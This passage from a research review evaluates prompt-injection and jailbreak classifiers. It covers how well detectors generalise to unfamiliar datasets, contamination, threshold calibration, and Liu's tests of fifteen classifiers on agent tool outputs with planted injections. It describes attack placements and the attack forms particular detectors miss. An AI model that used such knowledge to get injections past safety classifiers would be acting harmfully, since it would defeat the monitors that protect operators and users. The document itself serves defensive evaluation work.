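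Some of this accuracy probably reflects subject matter more than style. Nearly every Mosscap text is an attempt to get a password, so a classifier can identify the source by detecting the attack. Fomin tested whether information about the source overlaps with information about attacks by removing the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the sources, then classifying the texts. Held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average. Removing the source directions raised detection by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injected emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The directions that distinguish the sources must therefore also help to detect attacks, at least on some sources.

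### Features that depend on one source

Fomin then looked for individual shortcuts. Single activations are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as a request to play a robot. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, and about 47 are active on a typical token.

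A classifier trained on these features gives each one a weight. If a feature picks up something common to many kinds of attack, its weight should change little when one source leaves the training data. If its weight collapses, the feature was useful mainly because of that source. Fomin measures this with a retention score. For feature j, with weight wⱼ in the full classifier and wⱼ(−i) in the classifier trained without source i,

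retention of feature j = the lowest value of wⱼ(−i) / wⱼ over all sources i.

A retention of 1 means the weight did not shrink, whichever source was left out. A negative value means the weight changed sign, so a feature that had counted towards "attack" now counted towards "harmless", or the reverse. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma.

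Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts barely distinguished attacks from harmless texts and mostly indicated a text's source. The other six are harder to spot because, like useful features, they were active much more often on attacks. One of those six kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out of training.

The percentages depend heavily on the retention cutoff. A cutoff of 0.3 would count 14% of the top Llama features as shortcuts, and a cutoff of 0.7 would count 56%. The share also rises as more features are included, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200. There is no natural cutoff, so the 28% figure does not measure how much the classifier relies on style.

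A feature can also have a low retention score without being a shortcut. When two features carry nearly the same information, training can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the verdicts. A feature may instead represent a real attack that only one source contains. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password extraction attempts, so a feature that responds to requests for a password would probably lose most of its weight without it. The metric would mark that feature as a shortcut, even though asking for the password is the attack. Mosscap alone accounts for six of the 14.

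The score seems to measure a real property of the features. Those with high retention separated attacks from harmless texts better on average, and their activation rates varied less across the attack sources.

### Removing the shortcuts barely helped

If the 14 shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should improve results on held-out sources. Fomin removed them and calculated the AUC separately for each mixed source. The average AUC fell slightly, from 0.867 to 0.866. On individual sources, it rose by 0.028 on deepset and fell by 0.024 on jayavibhav. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

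The result doesn't rule out dataset style as an explanation either, because any of the thousands of remaining features could carry the same information about the source. The experiment does show that a developer can't fix the problem just by finding and deleting a few bad features.

Fomin tried seven remedies in all. Most are standard ways to make a model less dependent on where its training data came from:

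| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Zeroing the 22 shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Training the classifier's internal representation to hide the source | +0.4 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless texts within each source | 0.0 |
| Giving small sources somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Giving each source equal weight | −1.0 |
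| Removing the 16 directions that best reveal the source | −1.75 |

These changes are in accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with the 8.4-point gap in AUC, but they are far smaller than the losses of 16 to 25 points on four sources. Some of the averages also mask large changes on individual sources. For example, training the representation to hide the source raised accuracy by 13 points on one source and lowered it by nine on another.

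The seven failures are weaker evidence than they appear. The original classifier already balanced attacks against harmless texts, so one remedy was close to what Fomin had been doing. Three others only changed how much each text or category counted, which can't help a classifier recognise a kind of attack missing from the remaining sources. Fomin also describes the search for good settings as reasonable but not exhaustive.

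### Pooled scores can exaggerate the drop

The pooled AUC compares scores from 17 classifiers, which may not use the same scale. Suppose one classifier gives every attack in its held-out source a score of 0.4 and every harmless text 0.1. Another gives the attacks in its source 0.9 and the harmless texts 0.6. Each classifier ranks its own source perfectly, with an AUC of 1. But when the scores are pooled, the harmless texts at 0.6 rank above the attacks at 0.4. If all four groups of texts are the same size, the pooled AUC is 0.75.

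Medical statisticians know this problem from small studies. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) calls pooling very risky for estimating AUC because the estimate can be far too low. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) explains one cause. Holding out a positive case lowers the share of positives in the training data, so a model that falls back on the average gives the held-out case a slightly lower score. Holding out a negative case has the opposite effect. In the paper's simulations on random data, where AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23.

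The effect weakens when researchers set aside larger random groups, since a large random group has roughly the same mix of classes as the rest of the data. A source with only one class never has that mix, whatever its size. By Fomin's figures, leaving out Mosscap cuts the share of attacks in the training data from 47% to 41%, and leaving out Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, raises it to 52%. A classifier less likely to flag text would then score the Mosscap attacks, and one more likely to flag text would score the harmless Dolly texts. Both shifts would lower the pooled AUC.

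Fomin's training gave the two classes equal total weight, which should cancel most of this effect, but the scales may still have differed for other reasons. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some held-out sources to 0.73 on another. The scales should differ little in ordinary cross-validation, because the five classifiers train on nearly identical mixtures. Pooling could therefore widen the gap without any real difference in ability.

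Differences in scale between classifiers can't be the whole explanation for the gap, though. Each source that contains both attacks and benign texts has its own AUC, computed from a single classifier's scores. These AUCs ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, code and tables. An AUC of 0.655 means the classifier ranked texts only a little better than chance, and its scale doesn't affect that result. The evidence for a gap is strong, but 8.4 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

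A later study by the same company, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), changed the method. It used 13 datasets, nine of which contain attacks, and compared each held-out source's attacks with one shared pool of harmless texts. The AUC averaged about 0.90 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.94 on Qwen3.5-9B. David and Fomin give no cross-validation figures, so the gap between cross-validated and held-out scores is unknown, and they warn that differences in scale between the classifiers still affect the absolute values. Detection still varied between datasets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless pool, the Llama classifier caught 77.7% of AdvBench but only 4.9% of Mosscap.

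David and Fomin also raised the average AUC by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, and reading the activations at the end of that instruction. The gain was 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. Asking the model to sort inputs into meaningless classes A and B worked about as well. On Gemma, the instruction seemed to give attacks from different sources something in common. The direction that separated attacks from harmless texts had differed almost completely from one source to the next, but the directions nearly coincided once the instruction was added.

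### Related sources make the test easier

A held-out source may closely resemble sources that remain in the training data. Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench, the two big sets of harmful requests, one at a time, so the classifier always trained on the other. When Fomin ran a stricter test that held out whole categories of attack, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. It fell by only about a point for jailbreaks and indirect injections, so training on some sources in those categories had apparently done little to help the classifier detect attacks from the others.

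About 10.5% of the texts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless texts in purely harmless datasets. A classifier tested on one of these datasets had already been trained on some of its texts, so removing the duplicates should, if anything, widen the gap.

A test on unseen datasets can be easy if their attacks were written in the same way as those in training. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), from another team, describes a detector trained on Enron emails, some with injected instructions, and tested on unseen collections that included Wikipedia articles and Hillary Clinton's emails. Its AUC was at least 0.9996 on every one. But the same researchers had generated the injections for all the collections by the same method, so only the surrounding text changed. The results show that the detector had not merely memorised Enron's style, but not how it would handle injections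 written by anyone else. The AUC figures also apply only to documents cut to 100 words, and the researchers say that the threshold has to take length into account.

Counting held-out sources is therefore a poor measure of how demanding a test is.

### Results from other teams and other classifiers

The strongest independent evidence is in *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). They also trained probes, on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, but each probe's training data came from only one attack source and one harmless source. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new texts from the same sources, but caught between 0% and 43% of attacks from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sources left out of training.

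This is a much steeper drop than Fomin found. With Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the attack source used in training, compared with 90.8% in Fomin's test. The studies differ in several ways, but the most likely reason is that Fomin's classifier had trained on 11 other sources containing attacks, including HarmBench. Varied training data seems to help, though it doesn't remove the gap.

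Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether their probes relied on phrasing, which Fomin's removal of features could not settle. They had a language model replace the harmful content of each attack with something innocent but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these innocent texts as harmless. They then had the texts rephrased, and the probes classified 83% to 100% as harmless. Rephrasing kept the meaning, so the original phrasing must have triggered most of the false alarms. A simple program that counted words and short phrases was also more than 95% accurate on most pairs of familiar sources, so a classifier could score well on those pairs without understanding the text.

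The models contained the information that the probes missed. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the same models whether a text was safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on all four datasets tested. AdvBench and HarmBench are public, so the models may have been trained on some of their prompts, but the models were still much more accurate than the probes.

There is less evidence on other kinds of classifier. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector made of small neural networks. An early version did well on data like its training set, but its F1 fell to 0.46 on deepset, a dataset held out of training. In response, its developers added datasets with more languages and attack techniques. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports 12 tests in which detectors were trained on one dataset and tested on another. The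 proposed method was more accurate than an ordinary classifier in eight of the tests, and its accuracy was 1.6 points higher on average across all 12. Both methods made many errors. The proposed method had a lower mean false-positive rate (33%, compared with 47%) but missed a larger mean share of attacks (26%, compared with 17%).

Some vendors have begun to run the test themselves. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated their own product on 16 public benchmarks. Their headline F1 of 97.4% comes from ordinary cross-validation, with the held-out-source test as an additional check. In that check, the classifier scored well below its average on one source, ilion-bench, which they attribute to the benchmark's roleplay structure. Unfamiliarity is only part of the reason, since F1 on ilion-bench was 74.6% even in cross-validation, where the classifier had trained on other texts from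 it. Goehausen and Sousa also describe the average held-out score as a bound on how far performance will drop on new data, but it is not one, since performance on the next source could be worse than on any of the 16.

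## Why classifiers miss attacks outside familiar datasets

Held-out-source tests show that detection often falls on unfamiliar datasets, but they don't show why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the classifier was trained on the test texts from the familiar dataset, its score there was too high, and the evaluator needs a new test. If the new attacks take a form that was missing from the training data, more varied training data should fix the problem. If the new attacks are harder to recognise, extra data may do little good without a more capable model.

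### What each explanation predicts

Contamination occurs when test items appear in the training data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured its effect on models that detect security flaws in code. For each of three datasets, the researchers trained five extra models, adding between 20% and 100% of the test items to the training data. F1 rose almost linearly with the share they added. If contamination explains a classifier's high score, the classifier should score lower on new items, even those written in the same way as the items it has seen.

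An explanation based on form, meaning how an attack is presented, predicts nearly the reverse. An attack might appear as a short chat message or a field in a database record, and it might be worded as an open demand or a request with a professional pretext. A classifier that depends on form should catch new attacks presented in familiar ways, but miss attacks it trained on when their presentation changes. Two classifiers trained on different forms should fail on different datasets.

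If the new attacks are simply harder, most classifiers should do worse on them whatever their training, the classifiers' ranking should stay about the same, and a small amount of training on the new attacks should help only slightly. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) describes a way to test the last prediction, which is to train a model briefly on a difficult new dataset and then test it again. In language understanding, some datasets stopped being difficult after this training, which suggests a gap in the original training, while others stayed difficult.

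The second dataset may consist of attacks that the classifier was never built to detect, which alone could explain some drops in score.

### Young's 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available classifiers, including models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba. Most of the prompts came from public sources: JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks, and a set of ordinary chatbot conversations. Young's team also wrote 145 new prompts, many of which present a harmful aim as academic research, corporate security work or an appeal for sympathy.

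Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports separate figures for nine of the ten classifiers, and all nine were less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. Young suggests that contamination may be the cause, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this and that unfamiliar prompt styles could produce the same gap.

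The new prompts were unseen and also used different disguises from the public ones, so even a classifier that had never seen the public prompts might do worse on them. To measure the effect of contamination alone, Young would have needed new prompts written in the style of the public ones.

Publication alone evidently doesn't make a prompt easy to catch. The two jailbreak collections are also public, yet Young found error rates of about 57% and 55% on them across all the classifiers. Error rates on the JailbreakBench categories ranged from 9% to 28%. If the developers did train on the jailbreak collections, it did little to help many of their classifiers catch these prompts.

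### How the mix of prompts creates a gap

Young's headline figures are accuracies, which depend on how many harmful and harmless prompts a test contains. If p is the share of harmful prompts, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate,

accuracy = p × D + (1 − p) × (1 − F).

The new set has 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, so 93% of it is harmful. The composition of the public set is less clear, because the totals in the study's dataset table don't match its rows. The rows add up to 610 harmless prompts and 1,545 prompts overall, but the stated totals are 510 and 1,445.

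Young's results seem to leave out the 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench. LlamaGuard-3-8B, a Meta classifier, judged 21.8% of the harmful prompts and 97.3% of the harmless ones correctly. Its overall accuracy would be 48.4%, the figure Young reports, with 510 harmless prompts, and 51.6% with 610. The public set therefore probably had 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

With either version of the public set, a classifier's accuracy can differ greatly between datasets even if its ability doesn't change. If a classifier always catches 50% of harmful prompts and passes 99% of harmless ones, then on 800 harmful and 600 harmless prompts, as in the rows of the table, it gets 400 + 594 = 994 of 1,400 right, or 71%. On 135 harmful and 10 harmless prompts, its expected accuracy is 53%. The 18-point drop comes entirely from the different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. If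 the first set had 500 harmless prompts, the drop would still be about 15 points.

Balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on attacks and its accuracy on harmless texts, avoids the problem. The classifier in the example would score 74.5% on both sets. Narendra (2026) uses this measure in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* to compare classifiers on unfamiliar sources.

Young's tables contain enough information to estimate detection separately. They give each classifier's accuracy on all 510 harmless prompts together, and only 10 of those belong to the new set, so the remaining uncertainty is small. These are the results for four of the classifiers:

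| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Implied detection, public | Implied detection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point loss of accuracy is almost entirely due to the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both, but the public set also included hundreds of harmless prompts, which raised its accuracy on that set. Qwen3Guard's drop reflects a real decline in performance, because it was about equally accurate on harmful and harmless public prompts, so a change in the mix alone would hardly have affected its accuracy.

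Young recommends judging classifiers mainly by how well they generalise, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best because its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar prompts differs by only 6.5 points. But a small gap doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, since random guessing would have an expected gap of zero. Granite-Guardian caught about half of the harmful prompts and correctly passed only 66% of the harmless ones, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

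Some of its errors may have been missing verdicts rather than wrong ones. Young reports that it let through 12.5% of harmful prompts and classified 49.9% correctly. In the remaining 38%, Young's program presumably couldn't find a verdict in the reply. The classifier answered the prompt as a chatbot would, instead of classifying it, in 11.1% of its replies, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. An operator should worry about a classifier that does this, but it isn't evidence that the classifier had memorised a benchmark.

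### Why Qwen3Guard fell so far

Outsiders can't check directly whether Qwen3Guard's developers trained it on Young's public prompts. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), they used more than 1.19 million examples, some written or labelled by people and some generated. They started from example prompts for each category of harm and had language models write more, but the report doesn't give the source of those starting prompts.

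Some evidence suggests that Qwen3Guard's high scores don't come mainly from memorisation. It caught 94.9% of the 1,100 harmful requests in BELLS-O, the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues. The researchers generated and reworded 380 of those requests for the benchmark, so Qwen3Guard's developers almost certainly couldn't have trained on them. Qwen3Guard missed only about 56 requests in total, so even if all the misses were among those 380, it caught at least 85% of them. Most BELLS-O requests state their aim openly, and Qwen3Guard can evidently recognise new requests of that sort, which contamination alone wouldn't explain.

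The classifier's training method may explain why it handles disguised requests differently. For each category of harm, the developers chose keywords and had a model write prompts containing them. They also created pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar sentence structures, such as a question about making a weapon and one about making a cake. The pairs should stop the classifier from reacting to a harmless verb like "make". But they may also train it to rely on an explicitly dangerous object, and many of Young's prompts avoid naming one. The technical report doesn't test this explanation, so it remains a guess.

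Another part of the fall may come from disagreement about what counts as harmful. Young's published examples include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, and a plea for a late refund after a death in the family. Nearly all the errors in these two categories were false negatives, so Young must have labelled most of their prompts as harmful. A classifier that passes a safety question or a customer's excuse has not clearly made a mistake. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another (kappa of 0.89), but Qwen3Guard's developers might have labelled them differently.

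Qwen3Guard also has a third verdict, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context. Users can count it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the public benchmark Aegis, for example, the 8B version's F1 is 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. In describing the program that read the verdicts, Young mentions "safe" and "unsafe" labels but not "controversial". If Qwen3Guard judged many of the borderline prompts controversial and the program didn't count that as a flag, the measured detection rate would be too low.

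Young also tried seven instruction templates with five of the classifiers. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, which Young takes as a sign that it understands harm and doesn't just match patterns. ShieldGemma-2B's varied by almost 21 points. But changing the instructions doesn't change how the attacks are worded, and about 90% of the prompts in this trial were the public ones. A classifier could do well in this trial and still miss attacks disguised in unfamiliar ways.

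### Fifteen classifiers on agents' tool outputs

*Passing the Test You Trained On* separates the explanations more clearly because it compares several datasets and examines some of the training data. Its author, Zhuowen Liu of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, tested 15 prompt injection classifiers released between 2023 and 2026. The main tests used tool outputs, which are the records and messages an AI agent receives when it looks something up or performs an action.

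Liu generated harmless examples with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Liu ran the sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo supplies as the solution to each task, without a language model, and recorded what the tools returned. All 339 outputs, from 97 tasks, were harmless because nobody had planted any attacks.

Liu then planted attacks in places where an outsider could write text, such as the description of a calendar event, and reran the same calls. Liu labeled an output injected if it differed from the clean run and harmless if it stayed the same. With three attack templates, this produced 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

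Comparing the two runs avoids a labelling error that Liu made at first. Liu originally searched each output for the text of the attack. But AgentDojo splits long text across lines, so the search missed every copy of one attack and labelled the outputs containing it harmless. A classifier that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

The second source was τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Replaying its tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench contains no attacks, so Liu added attacks from InjecAgent to product names, which an outside seller could write on a real marketplace, and got 584 injected outputs. The third source was BIPIA, which has attacks inserted into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

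For each classifier and dataset, Liu set the threshold so that 1% of the harmless texts were false positives, then measured detection. These are the results for six of the fifteen classifiers:

| Classifier | Detection on BIPIA | Detection on AgentDojo | Detection on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
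| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. According to Liu, Mozilla.ai's 2025 comparison *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* used BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. That conclusion would have badly misled someone choosing a classifier to screen an agent like AgentDojo's.

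No single ranking of the datasets by difficulty can explain the results in this table. PIGuard catches a much smaller share of AgentDojo's attacks than of BIPIA's, while Horizon-Labs catches a much larger share. Difficulty could still explain part of a particular classifier's drop, but the classifier's history clearly matters.

At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks, but it also flags 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test. It gives the maximum score of 1.00 to a harmless message confirming a password change. To keep false positives at 1%, an operator has to raise the threshold above the scores of many harmless outputs. Nearly all the attacks also score below that threshold, so PIGuard catches only 2.1% of them. PIGuard therefore does poorly on text in an unfamiliar form largely because it scores harmless text too high.

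Liu confirmed that formatting alone can have this effect. AgentDojo returns its records as labelled fields, and removing the labels cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% while detection stayed about the same. Sheltron accepts a tag that identifies where a text came from, and changing the tag from "other" to "tool result" lowered its false-positive rate on the same harmless τ-bench outputs from 85.6% to 4.4%. Even with the labels removed, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks when the threshold was set for 1% false positives.

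PIGuard may also miss some attacks because it reads only the first 512 tokens of an input and can't detect an attack that comes later. It catches 73.1% of AgentDojo's attacks at the default threshold, so this limit can explain at most the 27% it misses.

### Which rankings carry over

Liu measured how well the rankings agree with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of classifiers and asks whether two datasets put them in the same order:

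tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship and −1 means exactly reversed rankings. As *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes, the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − tau) / 2, which is easier to interpret:

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite order |
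|---|---|---|
| Detection, BIPIA and AgentDojo | 0.01 | about 50% |
| Detection, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.28 | 36% |
| Detection, BIPIA and τ-bench | 0.31 | about 35% |
| False positives, AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.67 | about 17% |

If a buyer's agent resembles AgentDojo's, BIPIA results are about as useful as a coin toss for predicting which of two classifiers would detect more attacks. Even the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, rank more than a third of the classifier pairs differently. Prismor detects 72.2% of attacks on AgentDojo but 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron detects 20.1% on AgentDojo and 95.2% on τ-bench.

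None of the three correlations in detection is statistically significant, but with only 15 classifiers, there could still be a moderate relationship. The value of 0.01 may also exaggerate the disagreement, because eight of the classifiers catch less than 11% of BIPIA's attacks. The order of those eight means little, yet tau gives it as much weight as the order at the top. The large reversals don't depend on such small differences.

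Evaluations of chat models show similar instability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found that their rankings agreed no better than random ones. The four benchmarks cover different kinds of risk, so they may measure different abilities. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the safest and least safe of 13 models mostly kept their positions across harm benchmarks, but the models in the middle, where a buyer choosing between two similar products is usually looking, changed position, one of them across a range of nine places.

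False positives carried over much better in Liu's tests. A classifier that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too, even though the tasks and data formats differ. False positive rates on ordinary text were a poor predictor of the rates on these benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. If an agent had to stop whenever a classifier flagged a tool output, PIGuard would halt 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attacker present. An operator can measure its own false positive rate without collecting any attacks, by running a classifier on the outputs of its agent's tools.

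### What the training data contained

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could check it for test items. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes how the classifier, under its earlier name, was built from 20 open datasets, and lists BIPIA among the datasets used to evaluate it.

Zhuowen Liu found that PIGuard's training data also contains 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, some with attacks and some without. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data included 65 of the 75 attacks for emails and tables in the training half and 6 of the 50 for code, but none from the test half.

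The 95.1% in the table covers only attacks in the test half. When Liu included both halves, detection rose only to 97.9%. PIGuard therefore catches BIPIA attacks whose text it has never seen, provided they come in BIPIA's usual form, as the explanation based on form predicts. However, about 31% of BIPIA's clean emails and 22% of its clean code contexts were in the training data, so PIGuard had already seen some of the exact text around the attacks.

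InjecAgent allowed the opposite comparison, between known and unknown attacks in an unfamiliar form. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only in short prompts that paired an attack with a generic task. In τ-bench, the same instructions appear inside product records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one. The first figure should have been higher if PIGuard was recognising strings it had memorised.

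The second figure is based on only nine attacks, each repeated in several outputs, probably about 85 in all. The margin of error would be about 11 points if those outputs were independent, but more than 30 if PIGuard caught either all or none of the copies of each attack. The comparison is evidence against a very large benefit from memorised strings, but a modest one could easily have gone undetected.

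Horizon-Labs had the highest detection rate on both agent benchmarks, apparently without having trained on either. Its developers published the script that assembles its training data. Liu searched the five datasets in that data that contain injections in documents or tool outputs, and found no BIPIA attacks, AgentDojo templates or InjecAgent instructions. But the training data and the benchmarks share the same form of input, a structured tool output with an instruction planted in it.

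A classifier can also do reasonably well on AgentDojo when it couldn't have seen the dataset in training. Liu asked Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, whether each tool output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The model's training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out. It caught 78.3% of the attacks in τ-bench and 55.3% of those in AgentDojo, though the confidence interval for AgentDojo runs from 27% to 75%.

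Whether a classifier catches an attack seems to depend on the attack's wording as well as the text around it. Prismor's developers trained it on injections in prompts, and it does well on AgentDojo, where the attack templates contain explicit orders to do something else. It catches few of the attacks in τ-bench product names or BIPIA emails, where the wording is less like a direct order.

This evidence supports the view that the misses depend more on an attack's form than on memorised strings, but the direct evidence covers only two classifiers, because too little is published about how the others were trained. Horizon-Labs is also larger than PIGuard and can process four times as much text at once, so training on tool outputs may not be the only reason it does better. A controlled experiment would train the same model twice, changing only the form of the examples.

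Liu also searched only for exact copies, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters, so the search could miss paraphrases. Narendra checked public datasets for overlap in both wording and meaning. AdvBench shared few long word sequences with the other attack sources, but about 15% of its prompts closely matched one of theirs in meaning. For HarmBench the figure was about 10%. A search for exact copies therefore sets only a lower limit on contamination, and finding none doesn't rule it out. Liu's study also used fixed attacks, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do by learning which forms a classifier handles badly.

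### Whether the new attacks are harder

Nearly every classifier missed most of the BIPIA injections that ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task, such as answering a general question in the middle of summarising an email. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 93% of them, the next best classifier caught 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. If the study had not included PIGuard, these attacks would have looked inherently difficult to detect.

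PIGuard's success shows that a small classifier can learn to catch injected instructions, at least in BIPIA's format. It may have learned to recognise instructions that don't belong in a document, or it may have learned how BIPIA's builders insert them. The poor results elsewhere may also reflect what the classifiers are meant to detect. Liu asked the generalist models about unwanted actions and tasks, and didn't try other wordings.

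*Defusing Explosive Prompts* comes closer to the inoculation method. It tested three existing detectors on injections that tell an agent to act later, once some condition is met. The detectors caught between 13% and 53% of these at a false-positive rate of about 1%. After retraining on examples of the new attack, they caught between 88% and 99%, so they had failed mostly because their original training data lacked such examples.

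The retrained detectors had seen many attacks made the same way as the test attacks, and the researchers describe the gains as strictly limited to familiar data. Detection also depended on the surrounding text, even for the same kind of attack. Before retraining, PIGuard caught 40.5% of these injections in short documents but only 1.2% in the longer outputs of an agent's tools.

Narendra's results suggest that some classifiers already have the information they need to tell injected text from clean text, but make little use of it in their verdicts. Four classifiers, including LlamaGuard-3 and ShieldGemma-9B, had a balanced accuracy of 50% to 72% on indirect injections, where guessing would give 50%. Narendra then trained a simple probe on each classifier's internal activations and tested it on attack and harmless sources that it hadn't trained on. The probes reached a balanced accuracy of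 91% to 92%.

Narendra attributes this to training mostly on openly harmful requests, which taught the classifiers to pass nearly everything else. On direct attacks, which resemble that training more closely, the probes helped much less, and WildGuard's own verdict was 2.6 points better than its probe's. Developers may therefore be able to detect many more indirect injections by training on the right kind of input, without a larger model.

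## How thresholds and harmless examples change the result

The same classifier can look excellent or useless on the same attacks, depending on where the evaluator sets the threshold and which harmless texts the test includes.

### Two classifiers with the same AUC

Two classifiers can have the same AUC but catch very different shares of attacks at a given false-positive rate, so a buyer who knows only the AUC can't tell which one to choose. Suppose an evaluator runs two classifiers on the same attacks and 1,000 harmless texts. Classifier A scores 90% of the attacks above every harmless text and scatters the other 10% at random among the harmless ones. Its AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Classifier B scores every attack above 950 of the harmless texts and below the other 50, so its AUC is also 0.95. At a false-positive rate of 1%, A catches about 90% of the attacks and B catches none. At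 5%, A still catches about 90%, but B catches them all.

Real classifiers can behave like B. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that read a chat model's internal activations, using four chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmful and harmless examples. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for a family of attacks that append a machine-generated string to the request. It caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

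Average detection also fell steeply when the threshold was stricter. With Llama-3, MTK had a mean AUC of 0.962 across the twelve families, but its mean detection rate fell from 74.2% with the threshold set for 5% false positives to 17.4% with it set for 1%. At the 1% setting, no combination of detector and chat model averaged more than 41.6% detection.

### When a threshold moves to new traffic

To aim for a false-positive rate of 5%, an evaluator runs the classifier on a calibration set of harmless texts and sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed. About 5% of new harmless texts of the same kind should then exceed the threshold, but harmless texts of another kind may exceed it far more often.

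Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds this way on 200 prompts from Dolly, the set of harmless instructions, and applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, one collection of user prompts, depending on the chat model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%, but most of the detectors exceeded that.

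When the researchers set the thresholds on real users' prompts instead, false positives returned to roughly 5% and detection fell. On Llama-2, MTK's detection rate dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. The threshold that gave the higher rate had also flagged 23.6% of ToxicChat's harmless prompts. The chat models in this study are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

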